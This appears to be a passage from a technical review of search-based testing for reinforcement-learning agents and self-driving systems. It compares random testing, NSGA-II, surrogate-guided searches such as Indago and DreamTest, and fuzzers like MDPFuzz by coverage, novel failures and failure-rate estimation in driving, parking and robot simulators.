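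Three invented tests have limits of 1 metre for distance and 1 metre per second for speed. In test A, the car passes 0.2 metres from the pedestrian at 1.5 metres per second. In test B, it passes at 0.5 metres and 2.5 metres per second, and in test C at 0.8 metres and 2.0 metres per second. The car fails all three. Neither A nor B dominates the other, but B dominates C because the car is both closer and faster. The algorithm therefore discards C as it converges, even if the failure in C has a different cause, such as a pedestrian who sets out later.

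Once the algorithm has converged, only the front is left. With two fitness functions, the front is at most a curve along the edge of the area of failures. With m fitness functions, the failures have m dimensions and the front has at most m − 1. Sorokin and colleagues extend this to the test settings, showing that with n variables the failure region has n dimensions, while the settings that produce the front have at most n − 1, provided that no variable or fitness function is redundant. Tests along a curve can leave most of an area far from any test.

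Any finite set of tests, including a random one, is a set of isolated points, so the argument is about what happens as the budget grows. More random tests fill gaps throughout the failure region, whereas a converged search adds points to the same curve. A genetic algorithm with one fitness function should have a worse version of this problem, because it converges on the single worst test or a few that tie with it. Sorokin and colleagues do not examine that case.

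The second assumption rules out scores that stop getting better once a test fails. In Nguyen's formula every collision scores −0.05, so no collision can dominate another. With scores like this, an algorithm would not discard failures for being milder. But the scores would not make it spread the failures out either, so capping the scores would probably not be enough to cover the region.

The argument also applies only to the tests that remain when the search ends. A tester can keep every failure the search finds along the way, and these may not lie on the front. The theory does not predict how well these failures cover the failure region, so Sorokin and colleagues measured that coverage.

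### Random testing against NSGA-II

In the parking test, a pedestrian hidden behind an object walks into the car's path. The search varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian starts walking. The second system is a neural network classifier that recognises handwritten digits. It makes one decision per image, so it is not an agent that acts over time. Its tests are distorted images of the digit 5, scored by how strongly the network prefers a wrong digit and how faint the strokes are. Each system had three oracles, or definitions of failure, ranging from broad to narrow. Sorokin and colleagues ran every method ten times, with 2,000 simulations per run for the parking system and 1,000 images per run for the classifier.

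To measure coverage, they first had to find out where the failures were. For the parking system, they tried 25 values of each variable in every combination, 15,625 tests in all. The car failed in 558 of these under the broad definition, 90 under the middle one and 62 under the narrow one. They then took each failing grid point and measured the distance to the nearest failure that a method had found. The average of these distances is their coverage measure, the Coverage Inverted Distance (CID):

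CID(A, Z) = (1/|Z|) · Σ d(z, A), summed over every z in Z

Z is the set of failing grid points, A is the set of failures the method found, and d(z, A) is the distance from z to the nearest member of A. A lower CID means better coverage. Sorokin and colleagues illustrate this with two separate failure regions. The CID is 0.237 when several tests fall in one region and none in the other, 0.163 when a few fall in each, and 0.084 when the tests are well spread over both.

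They counted the failures from all generations, which gave NSGA-II credit for tests that it later discarded. They also tried a diversified version, with an extra fitness function that favours tests far from earlier ones. In each generation, this version also replaces the most dominated tests with new random ones. The average CID for the parking system was:

| Definition of failure | Grid points that fail | Random testing | NSGA-II | Diversified NSGA-II |
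|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 |
| Middle | 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 |
| Narrow | 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 |

NSGA-II never beat random testing on either system. Random testing had significantly better coverage in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, which used the narrow definition for the parking system, the difference could be chance (p = 0.08). Diversification helped, but random testing was still significantly better in four comparisons, and the other two showed no clear difference. A third Pareto method, which moves a swarm of candidates through the search space, did significantly worse than random testing in all six comparisons.

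Failure counts alone would favor NSGA-II. In one run with the broad definition, it found 429 failures and random testing found 89, but the 429 were bunched together. NSGA-II also found its first failure sooner, after an average of 1.5 iterations compared with 5 for random testing, though the size of this lead is hard to judge because the study does not define an iteration for random testing. The search is still a good choice for a developer who needs one failing case to debug, but random testing would have revealed more about the range of conditions in which the car fails.

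A search that clusters its tests in a small part of the space can still find as many kinds of failure as random testing. In *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared random testing with a genetic algorithm on a simulated surgical robot that withdraws a needle from an eye. They divided the needle's possible starting positions into 5,075 cells and ran 18,412 tests with each method. On average, random testing reached 52% of the cells in a run, while the genetic algorithm reached 12%. The genetic algorithm still produced seven kinds of failure, compared with six for random testing.

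The seventh kind occurred only once, so the two methods performed about equally. The genetic algorithm also had an advantage, because Jiang and colleagues used the results of earlier tests to choose where it started. The robot passes in most of the space, so 12% of all cells may include more than 12% of the failure region. Systematically running one test in every cell found only three kinds of failure, which shows how much results can vary within a cell.

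*Dynasto* (2026), a study of driving tests, grouped failures into clusters and found slightly more clusters with a genetic algorithm than with random search, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sorokin and colleagues cite two earlier driving studies with conflicting results on which method produces more diverse tests. Both studies measured how much the tests differ from each other, which does not require a map of the failure region.

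### Only small cases can be mapped

Sorokin and colleagues could map the failure region because the parking test has only three variables. Even so, the 15,625 simulations took 43 or 87 hours (the paper gives both figures). Six variables at the same resolution would require about 244 million simulations and take at least 77 years. They present CID as a tool for evaluating search algorithms, not for everyday testing. For larger systems, they suggest replacing the simulator with a surrogate model or evaluating the algorithm on mathematical test problems.

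Their cases also suited random testing, because failures were fairly common. Even under the narrow definition, the car fails at one grid point in 250, so 2,000 random tests should find about eight failures. If it failed in one configuration in 100,000, the same number of tests would have only a 2% chance of finding any. NSGA-II would then do better as long as its score improved as tests got closer to the failures.

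The table's results are consistent with this. NSGA-II's CID is 3.2 times that of random testing under the broad definition, 2.0 times under the middle one and 1.6 times under the narrow one. The search might overtake random testing when failures are even rarer, but the experiment did not include such a case.

Research on adaptive random testing, which spreads random tests more evenly, has a similar gap. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) looked at the smallest share of failing inputs simulated in each of 70 papers. That share was one in 1,000 in 24 papers, one in 2,000 in another 15, and as low as one in 100,000 in only one. Most of the simulations had four variables or fewer. Much of this evidence is therefore about failures that plain random testing would find within a few thousand tests.

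### Why neither kind of suite gives a failure rate

After a search has found many failures, a developer will probably want to know how often the agent will fail in use. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) define this failure rate for self-driving cars as the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from those the car will meet on the road. Estimating it requires knowing how often each scenario occurs, which they call the operational profile.

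An evolved test set cannot supply this number, because the search selects for tests that fail. The car failed 429 (21%) of NSGA-II's 2,000 tests, but it failed at only 3.6% of the grid points. For the surgical robot, 89% of the genetic algorithm's tests failed, compared with 3.4% of the random tests. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports a "failure rate" up to ten times higher with search than with random testing. This appears to be the share of generated tests that fail, so the higher figure comes from the search and does not mean that drivers will see more errors.

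Random testing gives a failure rate, but only for the distribution the tester draws from. Jiang and colleagues drew random starting positions for the needle in three ways, using different coordinates. With the same robot and simulator, 5.1%, 3.4% and 2.2% of the tests failed. None of these is the failure rate in surgery, where surgeons would choose the starting positions.

Passing a hand-written suite does not establish the agent's failure rate either. If the agent passed 50 scenarios drawn at random from those it will meet, a tester could claim with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 6% of cases. But people pick scenarios that are difficult, important or known to have caused trouble, so the tester cannot make even this weak claim.

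The bias can go in either direction. An agent that passes 50 difficult scenarios may do even better in ordinary use. But the developers may have kept changing the agent until it passed all 50, in which case the passes are weak evidence about how it would do on a 51st. Zhao and colleagues similarly point out that a suite can cover 100% of its criteria and still leave the remaining risk unknown.

Finding more faults also doesn't necessarily make the agent much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM programs in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults could reduce risk less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

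In one model, an agent's failures all lie in one region, which developers repair completely once a test hits it. If q is the probability of failure in use, the expected remaining risk after t tests drawn at random from operation is q(1 − q)ᵗ, which is q times the chance that every test missed the region. A designed suite instead has tᵢ tests in each scenario category i. If each of those tests has a probability dᵢ of exposing the failure, the expected remaining risk is q · ∏(1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ.

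Whether a scenario suite or random testing removes more risk depends on where the failures are. Suppose a suite has ten tests in each of 100 categories, and the car fails only when a child runs into the road at night. This category makes up 0.1% of real driving, and the car fails in 10% of such cases. The suite then has a 65% chance of exposing the failure, while 1,000 tests drawn from ordinary driving have a chance of just under 10%. Now suppose the car fails only when following traffic on a motorway, which makes up 30% of driving, and does so in 1% of cases. The suite's chance falls to just under 10%, and random testing's rises to 95%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better.

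Testers can still estimate a failure rate from designed categories if they draw the tests within each category at random from real use. They multiply the failure rate in each category by that category's share of real use, then add up the results. They can also use importance sampling, which means drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. If a tester makes night scenarios ten times as common as in real use, each failure at night counts as a tenth of a failure.

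This correction requires the probability with which the tester drew each test. A genetic algorithm does not normally provide it, because each new test depends on the earlier tests the algorithm kept. The algorithm may also have almost no chance of producing some failures, and no weighting can recover failures that never appear in the sample. A developer who uses a genetic algorithm to find failures therefore needs a separate sample to estimate how often they occur. Statistical model checking, one method that Mazouni and colleagues review, repeatedly simulates the policy in a formal model of its task. It estimates how often the policy violates a requirement and the likely error of that estimate.

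## Experiments on trained policies

Random testing did well against NSGA-II in Sorokin and colleagues' parking test partly because failures there were fairly common. Agents trained by reinforcement learning usually fail less often, because developers keep training them until they succeed nearly every time. Biagiola and Tonella trained three agents until each had passed its last 100 episodes (attempts at the task). They then tested each agent on 100 random configurations, and the agents failed on about one each, on average.

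Most methods for testing trained agents use the training log to decide where to search for failures, so their results depend on how well an agent's failures during training predict its current ones.

### Predicting failures from weaker agents

When failures are rare, a search has few examples to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato et al. addressed this by learning from related but less robust agents, which fail more often, and by reusing data from the agent's own training. They tested the method on a simulated humanoid and a simulated car, and report that it found catastrophic failures and estimated failure rates in minutes to hours, while standard random testing took days.

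In Biagiola and Tonella's method, a program draws many random configurations, a learned predictor scores them, and the agent runs only in the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. Later studies call this sampling or ranking. The method doesn't breed tests, so comparing it with a genetic algorithm that uses the same predictor shows whether breeding improves the search.

STARLA (Zolfagharian et al., 2022) uses a genetic algorithm to search over episodes, which are sequences of states and actions, rather than environment configurations. It recombines episodes, guided by a model that predicts which ones contain a fault. On two standard control problems, it found more faults than random testing. Splicing two episodes can produce a sequence that could never happen in the environment. This problem does not arise when the search changes only the starting configuration.

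### Indago's searches and the failures they start from

Biagiola and Tonella tested Indago, their surrogate-guided search, on three agents:

- **Parking.** The agent parks a car in a given spot. A configuration has 24 numbers, 20 of which record which spots are occupied.
- **Humanoid.** The agent must keep a two-legged robot upright for 300 time steps. A configuration sets 47 starting joint positions and velocities, each within 0.03 of its normal value.
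- **DonkeyCar.** The agent steers a car by camera along a road made from twelve commands, such as a left curve three units long. A valid road has at least three curves, does not cross itself, and includes a turn of at least 120 degrees but none sharper than 170.

Each method proposed 100 configurations per agent, searching for 5 seconds per configuration on Parking and Humanoid and 30 seconds on DonkeyCar. The simulators for Humanoid and DonkeyCar are not deterministic, so the two researchers ran each configuration in them ten times and counted a failure if the agent failed in more than half the runs. They repeated the whole experiment ten times, which took 210,000 simulations.

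The table gives the average number of failures. Both searches listed start from training failures and use the surrogate's gradient to choose mutations. Hill climbing mutates a single configuration, keeps the best result and repeats. Replay runs the finished agent in configurations where it failed during training, leaving out the first 30% of the log.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
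| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replay of training failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

Indago's headline claim of finding 50% more failures than ranking refers to hill climbing, averaged over the three agents. On Parking, hill climbing and ranking tied. Biagiola and Tonella prefer hill climbing to the genetic algorithm even though it finds fewer failures, because its failures are more varied. They grouped the paths that the car took when it failed and measured how evenly the failures were spread over the groups, from 0% if all were in one group to 100% for an even spread. On DonkeyCar, hill climbing scored 87% and the genetic algorithm 13%, which means that most of the genetic algorithm's 42 failures were much the same.

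On Parking, replaying old failures exposed more problems than either search did, without any searching. The two researchers found that replayed and newly generated failures tended to fall into different groups, and they recommend using both. But both searches started from old failures, and the researchers did not count how many of these the searches had returned unchanged.

Another experiment used agents trained in easier environments, such as a car park with no parked cars, which made the old failures of little use. Replay found one or two failures per agent. Hill climbing from random starting points found 3 on Parking, 12 on Humanoid and 10 on DonkeyCar when the surrogate predicted how close the agent would come to failing. The search can therefore find failures without starting from known ones.

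The surrogates were weak predictors. On held-out data from the Parking log, 24% of the configurations that the classifier predicted to fail had failed, and it caught 17% of all failures. On DonkeyCar the figures were 25% and 12%. Biagiola and Tonella chose classifiers that raise few false alarms, accepting that they would miss failures. This makes sense with a budget of 100 tests, but it gives the search little guidance toward most of the configurations where the agent fails.

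Unlike most studies of this kind, this one checked whether a competent agent could pass the tests that the trained agents had failed. Each agent resumed training in the configurations where it had failed, and in all three tasks the agent learned to succeed. The failures therefore came from weaknesses in the agents, not from impossible tests.

### Searching for different failures

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, tried to stop the search from repeatedly finding the same failure. Their tool, Indago-Nexus, uses NSGA-II or a similar algorithm with two objectives, the predicted chance of failure and the distance from tests it has already selected. They compared it with Indago's genetic algorithm on the same three tasks, with 50 runs of each.

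On Parking, Indago-Nexus found a median of 7 groups of failures and Indago found 5, although Indago found more failures in total (14.5 against 10). On DonkeyCar, the medians were 5.5 groups for Indago-Nexus and 3 for Indago, and on Humanoid both tools found one. The DonkeyCar result is less reliable because Indago-Nexus's runs varied widely, with an interquartile range of six groups, which is larger than the median.

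Bartlett and colleagues also report reaching the first failure up to 67% sooner. I give this result less weight because Indago's time was almost identical in all 50 runs, which suggests it mostly reflects a fixed search budget. Their experiment did not include random testing, so it shows the value of the second objective but not of the search as a whole.

### MDPFuzz and its replication

MDPFuzz (Pang et al., 2022) doesn't need a training log. It starts the agent in random states, then mutates those states and runs the agent again. It keeps a mutated state for further mutation if the agent earned less reward than from the original state, or if the run passed through unfamiliar situations. It judges familiarity by fitting two statistical models to the states seen so far. MDPFuzz is a fuzzer (a program that tests software with mutated inputs) rather than a full genetic algorithm, because it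 never recombines two states.

Pang and colleagues reported that the rule favouring unfamiliar runs helped to find more faults. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found severe bugs in the published code. In one task, the program stored the state at the end of each run instead of the beginning, so it mutated situations in which the task was already over. In another, about a fifth of the mutations changed nothing. After they fixed the bugs, the program found more faults without the rule than with it in three of the four original tasks.

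They then rewrote MDPFuzz and the simpler version from scratch and added random testing and three more tasks. Each method ran 5,000 tests, and they repeated each experiment five times, or three times for the CARLA driving simulator. The simpler version found at least as many faults as MDPFuzz in all seven tasks, including 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task. These results agree with the weak link that Hawkins and Alexander found between coverage and faults. In most tasks, MDPFuzz also spent more time computing familiarity than running the agent.

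Both fuzzers beat random testing in six of the seven tasks. They tied with it in Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft and a configuration consists of the horizontal and vertical force on it at the start. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspected that the failures were spread evenly, which would give a search nothing to guide it. But when they ran the policy from four million evenly spaced starting forces, they found the failures concentrated in certain areas, which led them to expect the fuzzers to win. They don't explain the tie. The policy fails in about 0.5% of cases, so 5,000 random tests should find about 25 failures, which makes random testing hard to beat.

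They also plotted the faults each method found. In CARLA and a navigation task with several agents, random testing seemed to find a wider range of faults, while the fuzzers concentrated on particular clusters. They note that two-dimensional plots of such complicated data can mislead, but Sorokin and colleagues measured the same pattern for NSGA-II.

### DreamTest: predicting the whole episode

Indago's surrogate learns only from the configuration and outcome of each training episode. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the logged observations, actions and rewards from every step. It uses these records to train a world model, a neural network that predicts the agent's next action and its result. Given a new configuration, DreamTest generates several predicted episodes without running the simulator or the agent.

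At every step of a predicted episode, the model estimates the probability that the episode ends there and how likely that ending is to be a failure. The score of configuration c over K predicted episodes is:

s(c) = (1/K) · Σₖ Σₜ termₖ,ₜ · ŷₖ,ₜ

Here termₖ,ₜ is the probability that episode k lasts until step t and then ends, and ŷₖ,ₜ is the failure prediction at that step. In an invented three-step drive, the model predicts a 20% chance that the drive ends at the first step and, if it continues, a 50% chance that it ends at the second. The weights are then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, with the third step taking the remaining probability. If the failure predictions are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6, the drive scores 0.02 + 0.32 + 0.24 = 0.58. DreamTest averages these scores over all the predicted drives and uses the result only to rank configurations, not as a true probability.

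Predicting the episode helps most when failure depends on what the agent does during it. Xu and colleagues measured ranking quality with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the failure rate for a random one. When they scored configurations directly, without predicted episodes, the area dropped from 0.393 to 0.177 on DonkeyCar and from 0.156 to 0.121 on Parking. It barely changed on Humanoid, probably because the configuration is the robot's starting posture and motion, which largely determine whether it falls.

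### Outdated outcomes and replayed failures

Before comparing methods, Xu and colleagues corrected two errors in how earlier studies had measured success.

One concerns the outcomes in the log. Earlier evaluations of surrogates treated these as the truth, although the finished agent may pass where it once failed. Xu and colleagues ran the finished agents again in most of the logged configurations:

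| Task | Configurations re-run | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Failure rate, logged | Failure rate, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5% | 12.8% |

The outcome changed in 2% of cases on Parking, 8% on Humanoid and 10% on DonkeyCar. These figures understate the problem because most outcomes are passes. At the logged failure rate, about 118 of the re-run Parking configurations had been failures, and 71 of them, or about 60%, became passes. The share of failures that became passes was about the same on Humanoid and nearly 40% on DonkeyCar. A surrogate that predicted the logged failures perfectly would therefore often be wrong about the finished agent.

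Chance, in the agent's exploratory moves or in the simulator, probably explains many of these changes, so not all of them mean that the log was out of date. If the agent had simply improved, failures would have become passes and rarely the reverse, but on Humanoid the two kinds of change are almost equally common. Xu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they cannot separate chance from real change. Running each one ten times, as Biagiola and Tonella did for their generated tests, would have helped.

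The other error is crediting a search with finding a failure that was already in the logs it started from. Xu and colleagues therefore count only novel failures, meaning those whose configurations differ from every logged failure's after all numbers are rounded to four decimal places. This rule removes exact copies but not near-duplicates, because a change in the third decimal place is enough to make a failure novel.

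### What DreamTest found

Xu and colleagues ran each method ten times. In each run, the method generated 50 configurations, and the simulator ran each configuration once. The surrogate methods in the table average the predictions of ten separately trained models. The methods they are compared with include Indago's classifier and four other models that predict failure directly from the configuration.

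| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest with ranking | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| DreamTest with genetic algorithm | 10.1 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| DreamTest with hill climbing | 14.5 | 19.9 | 4.7 |
| Best rival surrogate, with its best search | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Best result from random testing or MDPFuzz | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

DreamTest's lead over the best rival surrogate is statistically significant on Parking and DonkeyCar but not on Humanoid (p = 0.10). Random testing found an average of 0.5 novel failures on Parking, which fits the re-run failure rate, since 1.4% of 50 is 0.7. Over all ten runs, that is about five failures against an expected seven, a difference well within chance.

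The DonkeyCar figures are not consistent in the same way. At a failure rate of 12.8%, 50 random roads should produce about six failures, but random testing and MDPFuzz each found at most 0.7 on average. Over ten runs, that is at most 7 failures instead of about 64, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Xu and colleagues do not explain it. The random roads may have been easier than the logged ones, or the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way. If 12.8% is the right rate for random roads, DreamTest's 12.2 failures are only about twice what random testing should find, and the best rival's 6.8 are barely more than that expected number. DreamTest's apparent advantage over random testing on DonkeyCar therefore depends on the failure rate for random roads, though the comparison between surrogates does not.

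DreamTest was also less accurate on some configurations unlike those in its training data. Given one failing and one passing configuration from Parking, it scored the failing one higher about 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This fell to 63% for target spots missing from the training data, but was 81% for unfamiliar starting positions. The earlier concern that surrogates may miss failures unlike those they were trained on therefore holds for some kinds of novelty but not others.

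### When ranking beats the genetic algorithm

With DreamTest's predictions, simple ranking found about three times as many novel failures as the genetic algorithm on DonkeyCar. The two tied on Humanoid, and the genetic algorithm found more on Parking.

On DonkeyCar, an average of 36.8 of the genetic algorithm's 50 proposals made the agent fail, but 33.0 of these were exact copies of logged failures. After Xu and colleagues removed the copies, the remaining failures covered only 1.1 groups of behaviour per run, compared with 4.8 for ranking. They suggest that the world model was accurate enough to identify the dangerous region around a known bad road, so the search stayed near it.

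The algorithm's design probably adds to this. It carries its best configurations over unchanged, so it returns the original road if no mutation scores higher. On DonkeyCar, many mutations also break the rules for valid roads. Hill climbing took 30 to 40 hours there because it kept failing to build a valid road near its starting point. Ranking avoids both problems by scoring 3,000 new roads.

Search has an advantage in parking because failures are rarer there than in DonkeyCar. At a rate of 1.4%, a pool of 3,000 random configurations contains about 42 failures, and an imperfect predictor will rank many passing configurations above them. At the re-run rate, the DonkeyCar pool should contain almost 400 failures. A search can keep changing a configuration until its score rises, so it does not depend on what is in the pool.

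The replays also cast doubt on Indago's best result. In Biagiola and Tonella's experiment, the genetic algorithm found 42 failures on DonkeyCar and ranking found 5. When Xu and colleagues used a single classifier of the same type and counted only novel failures, the genetic algorithm found 0.4 and ranking found 4.2. The two studies used different training logs and numbers of tests, so the figures are not directly comparable. But many of the 42 may well have been replays, so the genetic algorithm's lead on DonkeyCar should not count as evidence that it finds more new failures. On Parking, it still led when only novel failures were counted, with 5.4 against 2.0 for ranking.

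### The cost of the predictor

Xu and colleagues compare failures per simulator run, which leaves out the time needed to train the surrogate. One world model takes about 20 minutes to train on Parking, so training ten in sequence takes more than three hours. Random testing, with a failure rate of 1.4%, would need about 1,000 runs to find 14.5 failures. If each run took ten seconds, the runs would take just under three hours, and random testing might finish first.

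DreamTest makes most sense for slow simulators and real machines; the case for using it on a small, fast parking simulator is much weaker. At one minute per run, the same random tests would take about 17 hours, and on a physical robot they might be impractical. A developer can also reuse the models for further searches on the same agent.

### Strategic mistakes in simulated football

An agent that plays a game against others can fail just by making a bad decision. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) introduced MADRID, which searches for game situations in which a trained team makes such mistakes. It keeps an archive of varied situations, much as MAP-Elites does. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the use of MADRID on TiZero, a policy for 11-against-11 games in Google Research Football. TiZero learned by playing against itself, with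 a hand-designed sequence of training tasks.

MADRID scores a situation by regret, the difference between how well the tested policy does and how well a better policy would do from the same position. Scoring by regret deals with a problem that Nguyen needed a special rule for. A search that scored situations only by goals conceded could place the opponent's striker in front of an empty net. Every team would concede from there, so the regret is close to zero and a search for high regret would not favor the situation.

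Nobody knows the best possible play in a football game, so the tester has to estimate regret by comparing the policy with others. If they all make the same mistake, the estimated regret is zero and the search discards a real weakness.

### Known failures and hand-written tests

Indago, Indago-Nexus and DreamTest all need the agent's training log. Xu and colleagues used logs of 5,099 to 12,000 episodes, with 132 to 836 failures. A company that trained its own agent will usually have such a log, but one that bought its controller from a supplier may not, and a rule-based controller has none. MDPFuzz or a genetic algorithm like Nguyen's would still work in these cases, because they only need to run the agent.

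None of these experiments includes a hand-written suite. The closest thing is the replay of training failures, a fixed set of known problem cases like the tests a company adds after an accident. In Biagiola and Tonella's results, replay beat both searches on Parking, roughly matched hill climbing on DonkeyCar and did worse than both searches on Humanoid. Xu and colleagues score replay as zero by definition, which is right for measuring discovery, but a developer checking whether an old fault has come back would still want to run those cases.

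Nobody designed the training failures, though, so they cannot show how well an expert's suite would do. Testing such a suite on Parking would have taken little work. The budget was 50 configurations, and an engineer could probably write 50 parking layouts in a day, starting with one where the target is between two parked cars and the agent's car faces the wrong way.

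## Experiments and tool competitions in driving and robot simulators

A parking layout can be described with 24 numbers, but a test of a complete driving system may need a road, weather, pedestrians and thirty other vehicles, and each run takes longer. In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) report an average of 1.2 minutes per simulation for an emergency braking system. At that speed, a simulator running one test at a time completes about 1,200 a day, and the automotive experts the researchers consulted considered searches longer than 24 hours impractical. With so few runs available, the search depends heavily on how testers encode the road and traffic.

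### Roads, rooms and traffic as genes

*A Search-Based Framework for Automatic Generation of Testing Environments for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2022) describes AmbieGen, a tool that represents every environment it generates as a table, with a column for each piece of the environment and a row for each attribute. For a road, each column is a segment that either goes straight for 5 to 50 metres or turns left or right by 5 to 85 degrees. A short road might go straight for 20 metres, turn right by 60 degrees, turn left by 45 degrees, then go straight for 10 metres.

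When crossover joins parts of two roads, the resulting road is always continuous because each segment starts where the previous one ends. However, it may cross itself, bend too sharply or run off the 200 × 200 metre map. AmbieGen gives roads with any of these faults a score of zero.

To test a robot, AmbieGen divides a 50 × 50 metre room into 50 strips and puts one wall in each. Three genes set each wall's direction, length and position. This encoding can produce long, winding routes, but no open rooms, because every room has 50 walls. AmbieGen would therefore probably not expose a failure that occurs only when the robot has space to drive fast.

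Ben Abdessalem and colleagues use nine variables to describe each test of the braking system. Four set the rain or snow, the fog, the visibility and the shape of the road. The other five set the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting point (two coordinates). Some combinations make no sense, such as thick fog with perfect visibility, and the places where a pedestrian can start depend on the road. Crossover therefore recombines only the five movement variables, preferably between parents with the same kind of road.

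Traffic is harder to recombine. Most earlier tools treat the scenario as the individual and each vehicle in it as a gene, so crossover moves vehicles between scenarios without changing them. *SCENORITA* (Huai, Almanee and colleagues, 2023) instead treats each road user as an individual, and a scenario as a group of 10 to 30 of them. Each individual has nine genes: an identification number, type, start, destination, speed, length, width, height, and whether it moves at all. Crossing a van with a pedestrian may produce a pedestrian who travels at 50 km/h, so the tool replaces that speed with a random one between 4.5 and 10.5 km/h, the range it allows for pedestrians. It also uses a route planner to check that traffic could legally get from the new start to the new destination, and corrects those points if not.

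### What the scores measure

Most fitness functions in this field measure how close the car came to hitting something or how far it strayed from its lane. scenoRITA uses five scores, each with its own oracle. Its thresholds for acceleration and braking come from the developers of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system.

| Score | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| Smallest distance to another road user | A collision, unless the other party was on a lane boundary or hit the car from behind |
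| Speed compared with the limit | More than 8 km/h above the limit |
| Time spent across a lane marking | More than 5 seconds |
| Strongest acceleration | More than 4 m/s² |
| Hardest braking | More than 4 m/s² |

The exceptions in the first row exclude crashes that the car can't reasonably be blamed for. They may also exclude some that a good driver would have avoided, for example by making room for a vehicle that was clearly about to cut in.

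Ben Abdessalem and colleagues define failure more narrowly. A run counts as a failure only if the pedestrian comes within 50 centimetres of the car's field of view, the system is more than 50% certain that it has detected a pedestrian, and the car hits the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h. A collision at 25 km/h does not count, nor does one with a pedestrian the camera never recognised. This oracle identifies cases where the system recognises a person and the car still hits them, so finding weaknesses in the camera would require a different oracle.

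The three quantities also serve as the fitness functions. One of them, collision speed, is set to −1 whenever the car doesn't hit anyone, so a near miss scores the same as an empty road. Until the first collision, only the other two can guide the search.

AmbieGen doesn't run the simulator during its search. It scores each road by the greatest distance that a simple mathematical model of a car strays from the middle of the lane. For robots, it computes the shortest route through the room with a standard planning algorithm that knows where all the walls are, and a longer route counts as a better test. This score is based on a guess that a robot with more turns to make has more opportunities to get stuck, and it doesn't measure how the robot under test behaves.

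### Breeding inside the dangerous regions

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues wanted to show engineers the conditions under which the braking system fails, as well as give them examples of failures. Their search algorithm alternates between NSGA-II and a decision tree, which splits the tests by one variable at a time to separate failing tests from passing ones.

One example decision tree was built from 1,200 tests, of which 21% failed, and it first splits the tests by road. On curves with a radius of 10 to 40 metres, 41% of the tests failed, compared with 2% on all other roads. On those curves, the failure rate was 51% when the pedestrian moved at 7.2 km/h or more, and 69% when the pedestrian's direction also met a further condition. The algorithm then runs NSGA-II for five generations inside each branch where more than half of the tests failed. It builds a new tree from all the results so far,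 which requires no extra simulations, and repeats the process until time runs out.

The team ran this method and plain NSGA-II 15 times each, for 24 hours per run. Plain NSGA-II produced 411 distinct failing scenarios in total, and the version with trees produced 731, or 78% more. Most of the gain came from producing more distinct scenarios of any kind (1,045 against 708), but the share that failed also rose, from 58% to 70%. Two scenarios count as distinct if they differ noticeably in even one setting, so 731 is not the number of faults found.

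NSGA-II was the only baseline, and it covered the failure region worse than random testing did in Sorokin and colleagues' parking test. Beating it is therefore a weaker result than it might seem, and the 78% doesn't show how the method would compare with random tests or a hand-written suite.

The descriptions of the dangerous regions may be more useful than the count. Over five to seven rounds, the average region shrank from 17.2% of the search space to 3.5%. By the end, the trees correctly classified up to 89% of the failing tests, but the algorithm had used those same tests to build the trees. Drawing new random tests inside each region and counting the failures would have been a better check, and would have taken little computation compared with the search.

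The researchers showed the regions to three senior engineers at IEE, the company they worked with, one of whom had collaborated on the study. The engineers found the descriptions easy to understand and said they matched their intuition that, on a curve, a pedestrian comes into the camera's view late, leaving little time to brake. They suggested using the regions to decide whether the car needed a camera with a wider view or a second camera, or when it should warn the driver to slow down.

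In the early results, curved roads were suspiciously absent from the dangerous regions. The team traced this to an error in the sensor's output that caused some collisions to count as passes. The error would have been harder to notice in a plain list of failing tests, because the mislabelled collisions would have been missing from it.

### AmbieGen on a road, a robot and a thermostat

Humeniuk and colleagues compared AmbieGen with random search on all three of its agents. On roads, they also compared it with Frenetic, another evolutionary tool. The car was controlled by the built-in driver of BeamNG, a simulator derived from a commercial driving game. A test counted as a failure when more than 85% of the car's area was outside its lane. The table shows averages over 30 two-hour runs, with the last row calculated from the others.

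| | AmbieGen | Frenetic | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads generated | 150 | 190 | 87 |
| Valid roads | 138 | 136 | 65 |
| Failures | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| Failures per valid road | 10% | 10% | 12% |

AmbieGen found far more failures than random search in the same time because it generated twice as many valid roads. Its roads were no more likely to make the car fail than those from random search.

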